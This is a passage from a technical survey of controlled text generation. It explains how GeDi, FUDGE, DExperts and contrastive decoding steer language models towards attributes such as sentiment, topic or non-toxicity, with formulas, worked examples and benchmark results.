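The generative loss L_g is the average negative log-probability per token under the correct code. The discriminative loss L_d is the negative log-probability of the correct label, computed from the whole text with the length-normalised Bayes formula. Minimising L_d trains the model to assign a text higher probability under the correct code than under the others. At λ = 1, L_d drops out, leaving ordinary language-model training.

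### Why the training domain cancels

"Cinematic" in the table shows the main advantage of comparing two codes. The guide has read little but film reviews, so it gives the word a probability of 0.60 in a story about a house. Text generated directly from the guide would soon turn into a film review. But the guide overrates "cinematic" under both codes, so the error cancels, as it does between an expert and an anti-expert. If the guide overrates a word by the same factor d under each code, the fraction becomes

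d · P⁺ / (d · P⁺ + d · P⁻) = P⁺ / (P⁺ + P⁻)

and d disappears. The word ends at 0.01, as in the base model. What survives is the difference between positive and negative reviews, which is roughly what a user who asks for a positive tone wants.

To test this, Krause and colleagues trained a guide on film reviews and used prompts from books. Human judges mistook the continuations for film reviews 55 to 61% of the time when the guide generated them directly, but only 2% of the time when it steered GPT-2 XL towards positive text. Both methods used the same labelled reviews, so this is good evidence that the contrast keeps the training domain out of the generated text and that the control code alone does not.

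However, the contrast cancels only what the two labels share, so its quality depends on how well the two collections of training text match in everything except the attribute. If negative reviews in the training data discussed plots more often than positive ones did, words about plots would count as evidence of a negative tone, and steering towards a positive tone would suppress them in any text.

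### What GeDi achieved

GeDi's clearest gain was in speed. With the 345-million-parameter guide and GPT-2 XL as the base model, it took 0.095 seconds per token, about 1.6 times as long as GPT-2 XL alone. That was about 33 times as fast as PPLM. Krause and colleagues also found that GeDi controlled sentiment more strongly than PPLM did.

For detoxification, people rated continuations on a scale from 1 (not toxic) upward. GPT-2 XL alone averaged 1.45. GeDi lowered the average to 1.17 with a guide trained on the mixed loss (λ = 0.6) and to 1.13 with a guide trained only to predict text (λ = 1), which reduced the excess over 1 by 62% and 71%. The discriminative loss did not visibly help, though with so few ratings the 0.04 difference between the guides could easily be chance.

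GeDi treats topic control as a yes-or-no question. Its guide model learned from news articles on four topics. Each training text began with a code for "true" or "false" and a topic name, which was correct in half the cases. The guide thus learned whether a name matches a text. During generation, GeDi contrasts "true" with "false" for the topic the user names. Users can also name topics outside the original four, and such names did steer the text towards their subjects, although the guide had never seen them as labels. The guide presumably got the meanings of these words from GPT-2's original training.

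All these results come from small samples and greedy decoding with a repetition penalty. Greedy decoding produces only one continuation per prompt, so the human toxicity scores reflect typical output rather than the worst cases. Liu and colleagues later measured the worst cases for both GeDi and DExperts, using average maximum toxicity.

An independent comparison by Lorandi and Belz (2026), *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, supports the main finding about control. It ran 12 methods on the same four sets of prompts and scored the output with three classifiers. GeDi produced the requested sentiment 91.2% of the time on average. LLaMa2 70B Chat, an instruction-tuned model from 2023, reached 90.7% with a plain instruction and 82.1% when the prompt also contained examples. On topics, GeDi averaged 84.0%, compared with 55.6%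 for the chat model with a plain instruction. GeDi used about 9 gigabytes of memory and the chat model used 138, but GeDi was slower, taking 2.8 seconds per text compared with 1.9.

The sentiment scores depend heavily on the classifier. GeDi scored 95.0% and 97.6% with two of the three classifiers, but 81.0% with the third. The third recognised only 73% of the positive reviews in a standard test, which may explain part of the gap, because GeDi did worse on positive text than on negative. It also came from the team behind Prior CTG, the method with the best average (92.6%). When Lorandi and Belz took a majority vote instead of an average, GeDi came first with 97.4%. The topic comparison favours GeDi because all three topic classifiers were trained on the same news collection as GeDi's guide, whereas the chat model received only a topic name such as "World".

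GeDi was weakest on fluency, which was measured by SLOR, the average log-probability per token minus what the words would get from their frequency alone. GeDi's SLOR score for sentiment control was 11.5, compared with 12.9 for the chat model given a plain instruction, and only two methods scored lower. GeDi also had the highest proportion of distinct two- and three-word sequences, so its texts were varied but less predictable. The comparison did not include human ratings of the texts.

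### FUDGE: predicting how the text will end

Yang and Klein (2021) wrote in *FUDGE* that GeDi worked well but relied on "several heuristics". Their own method, short for "future discriminators for generation", follows the factorisation more closely. Its classifier estimates from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the attribute.

FUDGE obtains such a classifier by changing the training examples. An ordinary classifier would learn from a ten-token sentence labeled "formal" as a single example, while FUDGE's learns from ten examples, which are the first token, the first two tokens and so on up to the full sentence, all labeled "formal". After one or two tokens, the classifier can do little better than predict how common formal text is in general, so its predictions are nearly the same for every candidate token and barely change the base model's probabilities. The predictions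 become sharper as the text gets longer.

To generate a token, FUDGE takes the 200 most likely candidates from the base model, appends each one to the text, runs the classifier on each version and multiplies the candidate's probability by the result. It then rescales the products to sum to 1 and samples from them. The classifiers were small recurrent networks, so 200 runs per token were practical. Cutting the list to 100 lowered the score on the topic task described below from 0.59 to 0.54, and extending it to 400 raised the score only to 0.61.

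Several attributes combine by addition. If attributes a₁ to aₖ are independent of one another given the text, then

log P(v | x, a₁, …, aₖ) = log P(v | x) + Σⱼ log P(aⱼ | x, v) + constant

and each can have a classifier of its own. The method needs only the base model's output scores, whereas PPLM has to compute gradients inside the model. This mattered in 2021, because OpenAI's commercial service for GPT-3 did not provide gradients. A user can also exchange the base model for a larger one without retraining the classifier, provided the two divide text into the same tokens.

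### Couplets, topics and translations

Yang and Klein first tested FUDGE on poetry. They gave GPT-2 Medium the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The model had to add a second line that had ten syllables in iambic metre, rhymed with the first line and ended a sentence. A program with a pronouncing dictionary checked all three conditions.

Separate classifiers predicted the metre, the rhyme and the end of the sentence. They were trained on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2 Medium. This collection contained essentially no correct couplets, so a single classifier for the whole task would have had almost no positive examples. Lines that meet only one of the conditions are much more common.

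| Method | Success | Grammaticality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 |

The fine-tuned model had been trained to generate text after a prefix specifying the metre, rhyme sound and sentence ending. FUDGE succeeded about twice as often as the fine-tuned model. PPLM failed completely because its classifiers used GPT-2's last internal layer as input and could barely predict metre or rhyme from it. Shakespeare's score is low because the checker rejects archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes.

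One successful line, which had to rhyme with "fear", was "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." Three syllables remained after "That's", so choosing "clear" next would have placed the rhyme two syllables too early. "Pretty" doesn't rhyme, but it fills those two syllables so that "clear" can be the tenth, and a classifier trained on prefixes can reward it for that.

However, the text became less fluent, with perplexity rising from 44.3 to 70.9. The constraint is also artificial. Yang and Klein acknowledged that a system like Hafez, which forbids any word that breaks the metre or rhyme, could satisfy the checker every time. That approach works only when a program can detect a violation as soon as it occurs, which is impossible for attributes such as formality.

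The second test was topic control, with seven topics, each defined by a list of words. The classifier estimated whether a given word would appear later in the text. Requiring every word on the list would be absurd, so the program added a fraction of the total instead:

(4/N) Σⱼ log P(wⱼ appears later | x, v)

where N is the length of the list. This amounts to asking for four words chosen at random. Success was the average number of different on-topic words per text from a second list, which the system had not received.

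FUDGE scored 0.59, PPLM 0.48, the fine-tuned model 0.28 and the base model 0.22. Giving the listed words a fixed bonus scored 0.14, below the base model, because it mostly made the model repeat those words. FUDGE's lead over PPLM was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and about half a word in an 80-token text is weak evidence of its topic. The human ratings are more convincing. In direct comparisons, judges found 74% of FUDGE's texts on topic and 45% of PPLM's, and rated FUDGE slightly more fluent (4.16 against 4.05 out of 5). FUDGE generated all 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

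The number 4 in the formula sets the control strength. Setting it to 2 gave a success score of 0.49 and a perplexity of 38.6, while setting it to 8 gave 0.76 and 56.5. Yang and Klein avoided such a multiplier in the other tasks because it departs from Bayes' rule. They had a reason to use one in the topic task, though it involves an assumption they admitted might be imperfect. Words on a topic list tend to occur together, so their probabilities are not independent, and adding them counts some evidence more than once.

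Controlling formality in translation was a harder test because the output also had to preserve the meaning of the source text. The base model translated informal Spanish conversations into English, and the classifier, which had no access to the Spanish, predicted whether the English would be formal. The table gives BLEU scores against more fluent human translations and the average probability of formality assigned by a separate classifier.

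| Method | BLEU | Formality | BLEU, tuned translator | Formality, tuned translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator alone | 16.98 | 0.45 | 22.03 | 0.41 |
| FUDGE | 17.96 | 0.51 | 22.18 | 0.48 |
| Translator, then a rewriting model | 7.87 | 0.96 | 9.63 | 0.97 |

The last two columns use a translator tuned on similar conversations. FUDGE raised formality only modestly, and many of its changes were corrections to punctuation or capitalization. The rewriting model made nearly everything formal but lost much of the meaning. It was trained on English sentences about entertainment and music, and it made the translations more like those sentences, much as GeDi's guide turned stories into film reviews when it generated text directly. FUDGE's classifier was trained on the same sentences, but it could only choose among words that were already likely under the translator.

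### Reducing the number of passes

Later methods have mostly tried to reduce the computation needed to run a classifier on each candidate. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) trains a small GPT-2 to score every prefix, as FUDGE does, but reuses what the GPT-2 has already computed for earlier tokens. Scoring 20 candidates at each of 100 steps requires processing about 101,000 tokens if the classifier rereads the text every time, but only 2,000 if it processes just the new token.

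That still requires a run for each candidate. A model can instead read the text once and score every possible next token in its output layer. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) contrasts the two designs and notes that separate runs limit how many candidates a program can consider. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists two recent one-pass systems. Like GeDi, they score all candidates together, but they don't need a second run for the opposite label.

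### Judging the text so far and predicting its end

When the attribute belongs to the whole text, the factor P(a | x, v) requires a classifier that predicts whether the finished text will have it. If a hotel review begins "The room was clean and the staff were friendly, but", a classifier that judges only the words so far would call it positive, while one that predicts the finished review should be much less certain, because "but" usually introduces a complaint.

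An ordinary classifier is trained only on finished texts, so its output on a fragment may be unreliable. *GenARM* (2024) attributes an earlier system's inaccurate guidance to its use of a reward model for complete responses on incomplete ones. This problem can also make it hard to reuse an existing classifier. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) uses FUDGE to control the difficulty of a chatbot's language for learners, and explains that standard classifiers were unsuitable because the predictor must estimate the difficulty of text that has not yet been generated.

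In principle, GeDi's Bayes formula also accounts for how a text might continue, because the probability that a language model gives to an opening is the total probability of all the complete texts that start that way. With a perfect guide and no length normalisation, P⁺/(P⁺ + P⁻) would therefore be the share of positive texts among all the labelled texts with that opening, and "but" would lower it correctly. Length normalisation breaks this equivalence because it averages the evidence per token. That average is not the probability of any outcome, and a decisive word counts for less the later it comes. In practice, GeDi scores the average tone of the text so far, sharpened by ω, while FUDGE estimates whether the finished text will have the desired attribute.

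The guide's prediction for a partial text should depend on how the base model would continue it. GeDi's guide instead reflects how film reviews or internet comments continue. FUDGE's poetry and topic classifiers matched the base model because they were trained on GPT-2 Medium's own output, but its formality classifier was trained on human-written sentences. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) treat both methods as approximations to a sum over every possible continuation, which is too large to compute directly. They argue that a classifier can reliably predict whether the finished text will have an attribute only if it implicitly learns how the text is likely to continue, which is hard, especially for rare attributes with few positive examples.

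## Adding an expert and subtracting an anti-expert: DExperts

GeDi runs its guide under two labels and converts the results into the probability that the text has the desired attribute. DExperts, which Liu and colleagues published in August 2021, skips this conversion. It applies the general formula, softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)), directly, with two separately trained language models as the expert and anti-expert.

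### Training the two guides

For detoxification, the base model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters. Liu and colleagues made the experts and anti-experts by fine-tuning GPT-2 models of three sizes (124, 355 and 774 million parameters) on public comments from a data science competition. Several people had labelled each comment. The anti-experts were trained on the about 160,000 comments that at least half of the labellers had called toxic, and the experts on the about 1.4 million that none had. One pass through its training set on a single graphics processor took 18 minutes for the small anti-expert, under three hours for the small expert and more than 14 hours for the large expert.

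The base model already writes mostly non-toxic text, and writes it better than an expert trained on comments. The expert's purpose is to match the anti-expert in everything except toxicity, so that the general style of internet comments cancels in the subtraction. Liu and colleagues did not present the expert as a model of clean language, and they considered it impossible to obtain a language model free of social bias.

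### Why truncation comes first

DExperts first truncates the base model's distribution, here to the nucleus with p = 0.9. It then adds the correction and samples from the remaining tokens without truncating again.

The reverse order would fail badly. Nucleus sampling on the combined distribution would keep a token like the fifth one in the earlier example, whose 98% came from an extreme ratio, and discard all the sensible ones. Truncation relies on a model's ranking being more reliable at the top than at the bottom, but after the correction the top may contain tokens from the bottom of the original list.

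The drawback is that DExperts can steer only when the base model's nucleus contains more than one token. If the base model gives one token a probability of 0.92, that token is the whole nucleus and the program must use it, whatever the expert and anti-expert logits are and however large α is. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35, the expert and anti-expert can affect which of them is chosen but cannot add a third.

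### Using only an anti-expert

Non-toxic examples from the same source may not exist. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which the base model serves as its own expert. Putting z in the place of z⁺ gives

P̃ = softmax( (1 + α)z − αz⁻ )

or, in probabilities, P̃ ∝ P^(1+α) / (P⁻)^α. At α = 2, this cubes the base model's probability for each token and divides it by the square of the anti-expert's.

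This version needs one fewer model, but the two models it contrasts differ in more than toxicity. One has learned from web pages and the other from toxic comments, so the subtraction also penalises harmless features of comments. The subtraction can also make the output less varied. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.50 and 0.25, and the anti-expert gives them equal probabilities. Cubing the base model's probabilities turns odds of 2 to 1 into 8 to 1, although neither token is related to toxicity. With a matched expert that also gives them equal probabilities, the odds would stay at 2 to 1.

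### How DExperts differs from GeDi

The two methods start from the same quantity. Let r(v) be the log-ratio of the next token v, log P⁺(v | x) − log P⁻(v | x), and let S be the sum of the log-ratios of all the tokens so far. GeDi's Bayes formula, without length normalisation and with equally common labels, was P⁺/(P⁺ + P⁻) for the whole text. Dividing top and bottom by P⁺ gives

P(a | x, v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S + r(v)))) = σ(S + r(v))

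where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. The two rules for choosing a token are then

GeDi: P̃(v) ∝ P(v | x) · σ(S + r(v))^ω

DExperts: P̃(v) ∝ P(v | x) · exp(α · r(v))

By Bayes' rule, exp(r(v)) is the factor by which the token v changes the odds that the text has the attribute. DExperts multiplies the base model's probability for the token by a power of this factor. GeDi instead uses a power of the probability that the text has the attribute once the token is added. Only GeDi's rule includes the sum S, so DExperts does not account for whether the text so far was good or bad.

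When S is very negative, the text so far looks clearly unacceptable. For large negative inputs, σ(u) is almost exactly exp(u), so GeDi's factor becomes exp(ωS) · exp(ω · r(v)). Since exp(ωS) is the same for every token, it cancels in normalization, which leaves the DExperts formula with α = ω. When S is very positive, σ is close to 1 for every token, so GeDi barely changes the base model's probabilities.

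The table compares two tokens that are equally likely under the base model. Token A is four times as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert, and token B is a quarter as likely. Both exponents are 1.

| Text so far | Odds that it is acceptable | GeDi: A's odds against B | DExperts: A's odds against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly unacceptable | 1 to 100 | 15.4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| Undecided | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
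| Clearly acceptable | 100 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 | 16 to 1 |

Between the extremes, GeDi behaves roughly like DExperts with a varying control strength. The slope of log σ(u) is 1 − σ(u), so for small log-ratios the effective strength is ω(1 − σ(S)), which is ω times the probability that the text so far is unacceptable.

Length normalisation changes this, because it divides S + r(v) by the number of tokens t. If the text is about equally likely under both labels and GeDi's learned scale factor is 1, the effective strength is ω/(2t). With ω = 30, the value Krause and colleagues recommended and Liu and colleagues used, the strength is 3 at the fifth token and 0.75 at the twentieth. In practice, GeDi therefore steers strongly at the start and more weakly later, whereas DExperts applies the same α throughout.

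Which behaviour is better depends on the attribute. One slur makes a passage toxic however polite the preceding hundred words were, so it is a mistake to let polite text offset a slur, as GeDi's sum does. For sentiment, GeDi's rule is better justified, because a positive review can contain a complaint and remain positive. DExperts keeps suppressing such complaints even though they would do no harm.

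### Detoxification results

Liu and colleagues drew 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each, with α = 2. PPLM was so slow that they ran it on only 1,000 of the prompts. Time is in seconds per continuation.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.094 |
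| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.6 | – |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.094 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.248 |
| DExperts, small guides | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.186 |
| DExperts, medium guides | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.5 | 0.240 |
| DExperts, large guides | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.334 |

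DExperts reduced the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from about half, without steering, to about one in eight. The two larger versions of DExperts had perplexity close to that of DAPT, which required further training of the whole base model and reduced toxicity much less.

Generating text from the non-toxic expert alone, a model trained on 1.4 million harmless comments, lowered average maximum toxicity by only 0.04. DExperts lowered it by 0.21 by contrasting the same expert with the anti-expert, so most of the benefit came from the contrast. Training a model to imitate acceptable comments evidently does little to stop it from producing toxic ones.

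The version with only an anti-expert also did slightly better than GeDi and needed no non-toxic examples. But perplexity doubled, and the share of distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.85 to 0.73, compared with 0.83 or 0.84 for the full method. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the weaker contrast between a toxic comment model and a general one. The sharpening described above probably also caused some of the loss in variety.

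DExperts concludes from its comparison with GeDi that combining the models' probabilities directly works better than using them to estimate the probability of a class. The experiment doesn't isolate that choice, because GeDi ran with its own guide, its own filter for discarding tokens and a penalty on repeated words, which may have contributed to its perplexity of 60.

The DExperts paper also reports a human evaluation on 120 of the prompts, in which three raters compared each pair of continuations. In comparisons with GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi, raters more often judged the DExperts text to be the less toxic of the two. They chose DExperts as less toxic than unsteered GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than the reverse, and judged the two equally fluent. A small margin is to be expected because most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless, whereas the automatic measures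 are based on the worst of 25 continuations.

### How little the guides need

The small guides removed slightly more toxicity than the large ones, though their output was less fluent. A model with a sixth of the base model's parameters can evidently identify which of the likely next words lead towards abuse, even if it writes less well itself. With small guides, DExperts took twice as long as GPT-2 alone.

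The guides need little data, too. Liu and colleagues trained new pairs on subsets of the comments, the smallest of which had 40,960 tokens for each guide. That is about 650 comments, less than 0.4% of the toxic set, and training took about three minutes. The resulting pair brought average maximum toxicity down to roughly GeDi's level, and larger training sets lowered it further. So few comments could hardly have taught GPT-2 the many forms that abuse takes. It had probably learned these from web pages in its original training, and training on the comments only made it draw on that knowledge. Needing so little data makes it practical to train an anti-expert for one community's idea of offensive language, which was the use Liu and colleagues had in mind.

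DExperts also steered GPT-3, whose weights were not available. OpenAI's service returned only the 100 highest log-probabilities at each step, but the method could use these in place of logits, and the limit of 100 served as the truncation. GPT-2 and GPT-3 also divide text into the same tokens, as the method requires. With large GPT-2 models as the expert and anti-expert, the average maximum toxicity of GPT-3 Ada fell from 0.525 to 0.293 and its toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111, about the same improvement as on GPT-2.

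### Steering sentiment

To control sentiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one model on positive film reviews and another on negative ones, using fewer than 5,000 reviews for each. The sign of α determines which model the text is steered towards, so they used the same pair for both directions, with α = 3.2 for positive text and α = −3.2 for negative text.

They chose the prompts by how GPT-2 Large continued them. "Neutral" prompts led to 12 or 13 positive continuations out of 25, "negative" prompts to none and "positive" prompts to 24 or 25. The hardest test was to continue a negative prompt positively or a positive prompt negatively. The table gives the percentage of continuations that a classifier called positive. In the last column, the aim was a negative tone, so lower is better.

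| Method | Neutral prompts, aiming for positive | Negative prompts, aiming for positive | Perplexity, aiming for positive | Positive prompts, aiming for negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 50.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 | 99.1 |
| PPLM | 52.7 | 8.7 | 142.1 | 89.7 |
| CTRL | 61.8 | 18.9 | 43.8 | 79.1 |
| DAPT | 77.2 | 14.2 | 30.5 | 87.4 |
| GeDi | 86.0 | 26.8 | 58.4 | 39.6 |
| Expert for the wanted tone, alone | 79.8 | 43.8 | 64.3 | 61.7 |
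| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7 | 4.4 | 46.0 | 93.8 |
| DExperts, small guides | 94.6 | 31.6 | 42.1 | 45.3 |
| DExperts, large guides | 94.5 | 36.4 | 45.8 | 36.0 |

DExperts almost always succeeded on neutral prompts. On negative prompts it produced a positive continuation only about a third of the time, up from zero. The positive expert alone did better on these prompts, at 43.8%, but only by turning every text into a film review, which is reflected in its high perplexity.

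When a negative model was subtracted without adding a positive one, only 4.4% of the continuations of negative prompts were positive. The same method had beaten GeDi at detoxification, probably because almost everything people write is non-toxic, so moving away from toxic text in any direction is enough. Moving away from negative text leads mostly to neutral text, and an expert is needed to steer toward positive text. Part of the gap may also come from the weaker setting used for the version with only an anti-expert, an α of 2.

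Negative steering was easier than positive steering. With large guides, 64% of the continuations of positive prompts turned negative, while 36% of the continuations of negative prompts turned positive. Liu and colleagues suspected that positive openings are inherently easier to turn negative than the reverse. On positive prompts, human raters preferred DExperts for negative tone 62 to 78% of the time against every method except GeDi. GeDi came close on tone but was clearly worse on fluency and relevance.

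The test favours DExperts in one respect, because the classifier that scored the results was trained on the same collection of film reviews as DExperts' guides, while GeDi's guide was trained on a different one. This cannot explain DExperts' whole lead, since retraining GeDi on the shared collection made its results one or two points worse.

Liu and colleagues then varied α from −3.4 to 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts. The share of positive texts changed smoothly with α, and perplexity rose as α moved away from zero. They chose 3.2 because beyond about that point, tone changed less for each further loss of fluency. For the opening "Trust in automation can only evolve from", unsteered GPT-2 continued with "within the market itself". At α = 3.2 it continued with "awareness and acceptance of the importance of automation", and at −3.2 with "bad thinking". For toxicity, values of α from 1.0 to 2.2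 gave a similarly smooth curve, so a user can choose a point on it without retraining.

Liu and colleagues also tried to rewrite existing sentences. They replaced the base model with BART, a network trained to reconstruct its input, and gave the original sentence only to BART, just as only the recogniser receives the audio in the density ratio method. "I love cats and seeing them play with yarn" became a sentence in which the cats play with rotten cereal. A sentence about good food and rude staff became "A very nice restaurant", which has the right tone but loses the original meaning. They presented these examples as a direction that needed more work.

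### DExperts as a baseline since 2025

Detoxification papers still compare their methods with DExperts, and the results vary widely with the test. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) applied the original guides to GPT-2 Small with α = 1.5, and the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2% to zero. They generated only one continuation per prompt, so this figure is not comparable with the toxicity probabilities above. Even the lowest of those, 0.118 over 25 continuations, implies that at least about 0.5% of single continuations were toxic, so a result of exactly zero may be partly due to the sample size.

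On prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of hateful statements that avoid slurs and swearing, 1.5% of the continuations were toxic. Surana and colleagues attributed this to training the anti-expert mainly on open abuse. That is plausible, but they did not report how often unsteered GPT-2 produced toxic continuations on the same prompts.

Surana and colleagues also found that DExperts took ten times as long as GPT-2, at 2.0 seconds against 0.2. Liu and colleagues had measured a factor of about 3.6 with three equally large models, so most of the difference probably lies in the implementation. On ToxiGen the time rose to 3.2 seconds. Continuations in that test were up to 30 tokens long instead of 20, which would account for nearly all of the increase. Surana and colleagues attributed it to difficult prompts needing more work, but DExperts does the same computation for every token.

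Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) report a much less favourable result in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. They reran the older methods on GPT-2 Large with 1,199 prompts chosen for being likely to provoke toxic text. DExperts lowered average maximum toxicity only from 0.591 to 0.527, while GeDi lowered it to 0.297. The paper's own method reached 0.156 by making small changes to the numbers that represent the prompt's words and keeping the changes that lowered the toxicity score. This method had an advantage because it used the same scorer that graded the results.

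DExperts also left perplexity almost unchanged, at 4.18 against 4.13, which suggests that it mostly reproduced the base model's text. The sampling temperature of 0.1 may be responsible, because it makes a token that was twice as likely as another 1,024 times as likely. If the program lowers the temperature before truncating, the nucleus will often contain a single token, and the expert and anti-expert will then have no effect on which token is sampled.

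DExperts has had mixed results on newer base models. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, tested it on versions of Llama 3 without instruction tuning and had GPT-4o judge whether each text had the intended attribute. For toxicity, DExperts succeeded 76.9% of the time, close to the best method's 78.3% and far above GeDi's 52.6%. For politeness on the 8-billion-parameter model, DExperts succeeded 68.8% of the time, compared with 77.2% for the best method, but its text had much lower perplexity (15.6 against 25.9).

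For three levels of reading difficulty, DExperts had an accuracy of 35.1% on the larger model and 15.6% on a smaller one, where guessing would give about 33%. These figures are weak evidence because the test of DExperts probably covered only one of the three levels. The accompanying precision (33.33%) and recall (a third of the accuracy), each averaged over the three levels, would result if all the scored texts had the same target level. Still, a contrast between two models suits the two ends of a scale better than a middle level.

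An and colleagues call the best method in these tests SWAI. It uses no guide models. Instead, it uses token counts to measure how typical each token is of the wanted kind of text, then adds 1.5 to the logits of the most typical half of the base model's top 100 candidates. This is close to vocabulary shifting, which had done poorly on GPT-2 in 2020. SWAI's success indicates that context matters less than the earlier result suggested, at least when only words that already fit receive the bonus.

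Some later tables mix incompatible numbers. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the 2021 toxicity scores for GeDi (0.363) and PPLM (0.520) beside a new GPT-2 baseline of 0.385, although the 2021 baseline was 0.527. As a result, PPLM appears to make the model considerably more toxic. The paper's estimate that GeDi and DExperts each take two to three times as long to run as the base model does agree with the original measurements. Its own method, which uses a simple statistical model to predict how the text will continue, adds only 14% to the running time.

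### The contrast as a component

In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) used the subtraction to prepare training data instead of applying it whenever a model generates text. They tuned GPT-2 XL on hate speech to make an anti-expert. They then generated text from log P − log P⁻ alone, using only tokens that were plausible under the base model, and tuned other models on that text. Those models can use a different tokenizer from GPT-2 XL's, which DExperts does not allow.

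Lu and colleagues explain why this should work with a first-order approximation. If θ stands for the weights of the base model and θ⁻ for those of the toxic one, then for a text x

log P(x) − log P⁻(x) ≈ (θ − θ⁻) · ∇ log P(x)

The gradient ∇ log P(x) is the direction in which training on x would move the weights. A text scores highly when that direction opposes the change that made the model toxic, so training on such texts partly undoes that change in models that share the toxic tendency. The effect resembles that of task arithmetic, which subtracts the weight change directly.

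Tuning LLaMA2-7B on the generated text lowered its toxicity probability from 0.58 to 0.29, while DExperts with only an anti-expert lowered it to 0.45. On Falcon-7B, DExperts did slightly better, reaching 0.30 compared with 0.33 for tuning. But tuning also reduced LLaMA2's distinct-2 from 0.42 to 0.24 and its accuracy on a general knowledge test from 41.7% to about 36%. DExperts reduced them less, to 0.39 and 39.7%.

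The same experiments showed that a control strength carries over poorly from one model to another. Without steering, GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B both had a perplexity of about 17. With only an anti-expert and α = 1.8, perplexity rose to 69 on GPT-2 XL and to 26 on OPT. α therefore needs to be tuned separately for each base model.

A fixed α also gives the ratio between expert and anti-expert probabilities the same weight at every step. *CoGate* (2026), which applies the same family of methods to writing secure code, objects that this ratio measures how strongly one model prefers a token relative to the other, but not how confident the expert is at that step. For example, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05 give the same ratio as 0.0005 and 0.00005.

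In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the penalty at each step. They asked an instruction-following model to rewrite hateful text harmlessly and ran a small toxic model beside it. The more the two models' predictions differed, the more tokens the program penalised and the larger the penalty. Tuning GPT-2 XL on text rewritten with the prompt alone lowered its toxicity probability from 0.54 to 0.48. Tuning it on text rewritten with the toxic model as well lowered the probability to 0.26.

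That result came from a 3-billion-parameter rewriting model and a 0.5-billion-parameter toxic model, about the same size ratio as between GPT-2 Large and Liu and colleagues' small guides. When Shao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter rewriting model, the contrast had almost no effect. The toxic model may have been too small to guide it, but the larger rewriting model was also better at following the instruction to remove the toxicity, so there was less left for the subtraction to remove.

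## Subtracting a smaller model to improve quality: contrastive decoding

DExperts steers text away from a chosen attribute and needs examples of that attribute. Contrastive decoding uses the same kind of subtraction to improve text in general. It subtracts a smaller model of the same family, so it needs no labelled examples and no training.

Contrastive decoding addresses two faults in generated text. The most likely text is repetitive, and sampled text drifts off topic. Larger models reduce these faults only slowly. When Li and colleagues generated the most likely text with GPT-2 XL, 71% of the four-word sequences were repeats. With the far larger GPT-3, 40% were still repeats, and sampled text from the two models drifted about equally.

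Small models have the same faults as large ones to a greater degree, so they help identify those faults. In one example, the large model gave much of its probability to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which the text had already used, and only 0.1 to the correct continuation, "1961". The small model also gave the repeated words high probability but gave "1961" far less than the large model did, so dividing the large model's probabilities by the small model's put "1961" well ahead.

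### The objective and its threshold

Li and colleagues call the large model the expert and the small one the amateur. If P_E and P_A are their probabilities, each candidate token i receives the score

score(i) = log P_E(i) − log P_A(i), if P_E(i) ≥ η · maxⱼ P_E(j)

and minus infinity otherwise. The condition is the plausibility threshold. With η = 0.1, the value they used throughout, a token must be at least a tenth as likely as the expert's top token. A beam search that keeps five partial texts then looks for the continuation with the highest total score.

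Without the threshold, an absurd token can get the highest score. In the example above, "NetMessage" had a probability of only 3×10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8×10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur, but its log-ratio is 10.6, much higher than that of "1961" or "Hawaii".

The log-ratio also penalises tokens that are obviously right. For example, the tokenizer splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its log-ratio is only 0.0006 and worse continuations score higher. The threshold removes these continuations, because a token needs a probability of 0.099 to qualify and the other tokens together have only about 0.01. Once the expert's top token exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91, no other token can qualify and the amateur has no influence. If the top token has a probability of only 0.02, several hundred tokens may qualify.

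O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed how the objective relates to DExperts with only an anti-expert. With the amateur as the anti-expert, that version becomes

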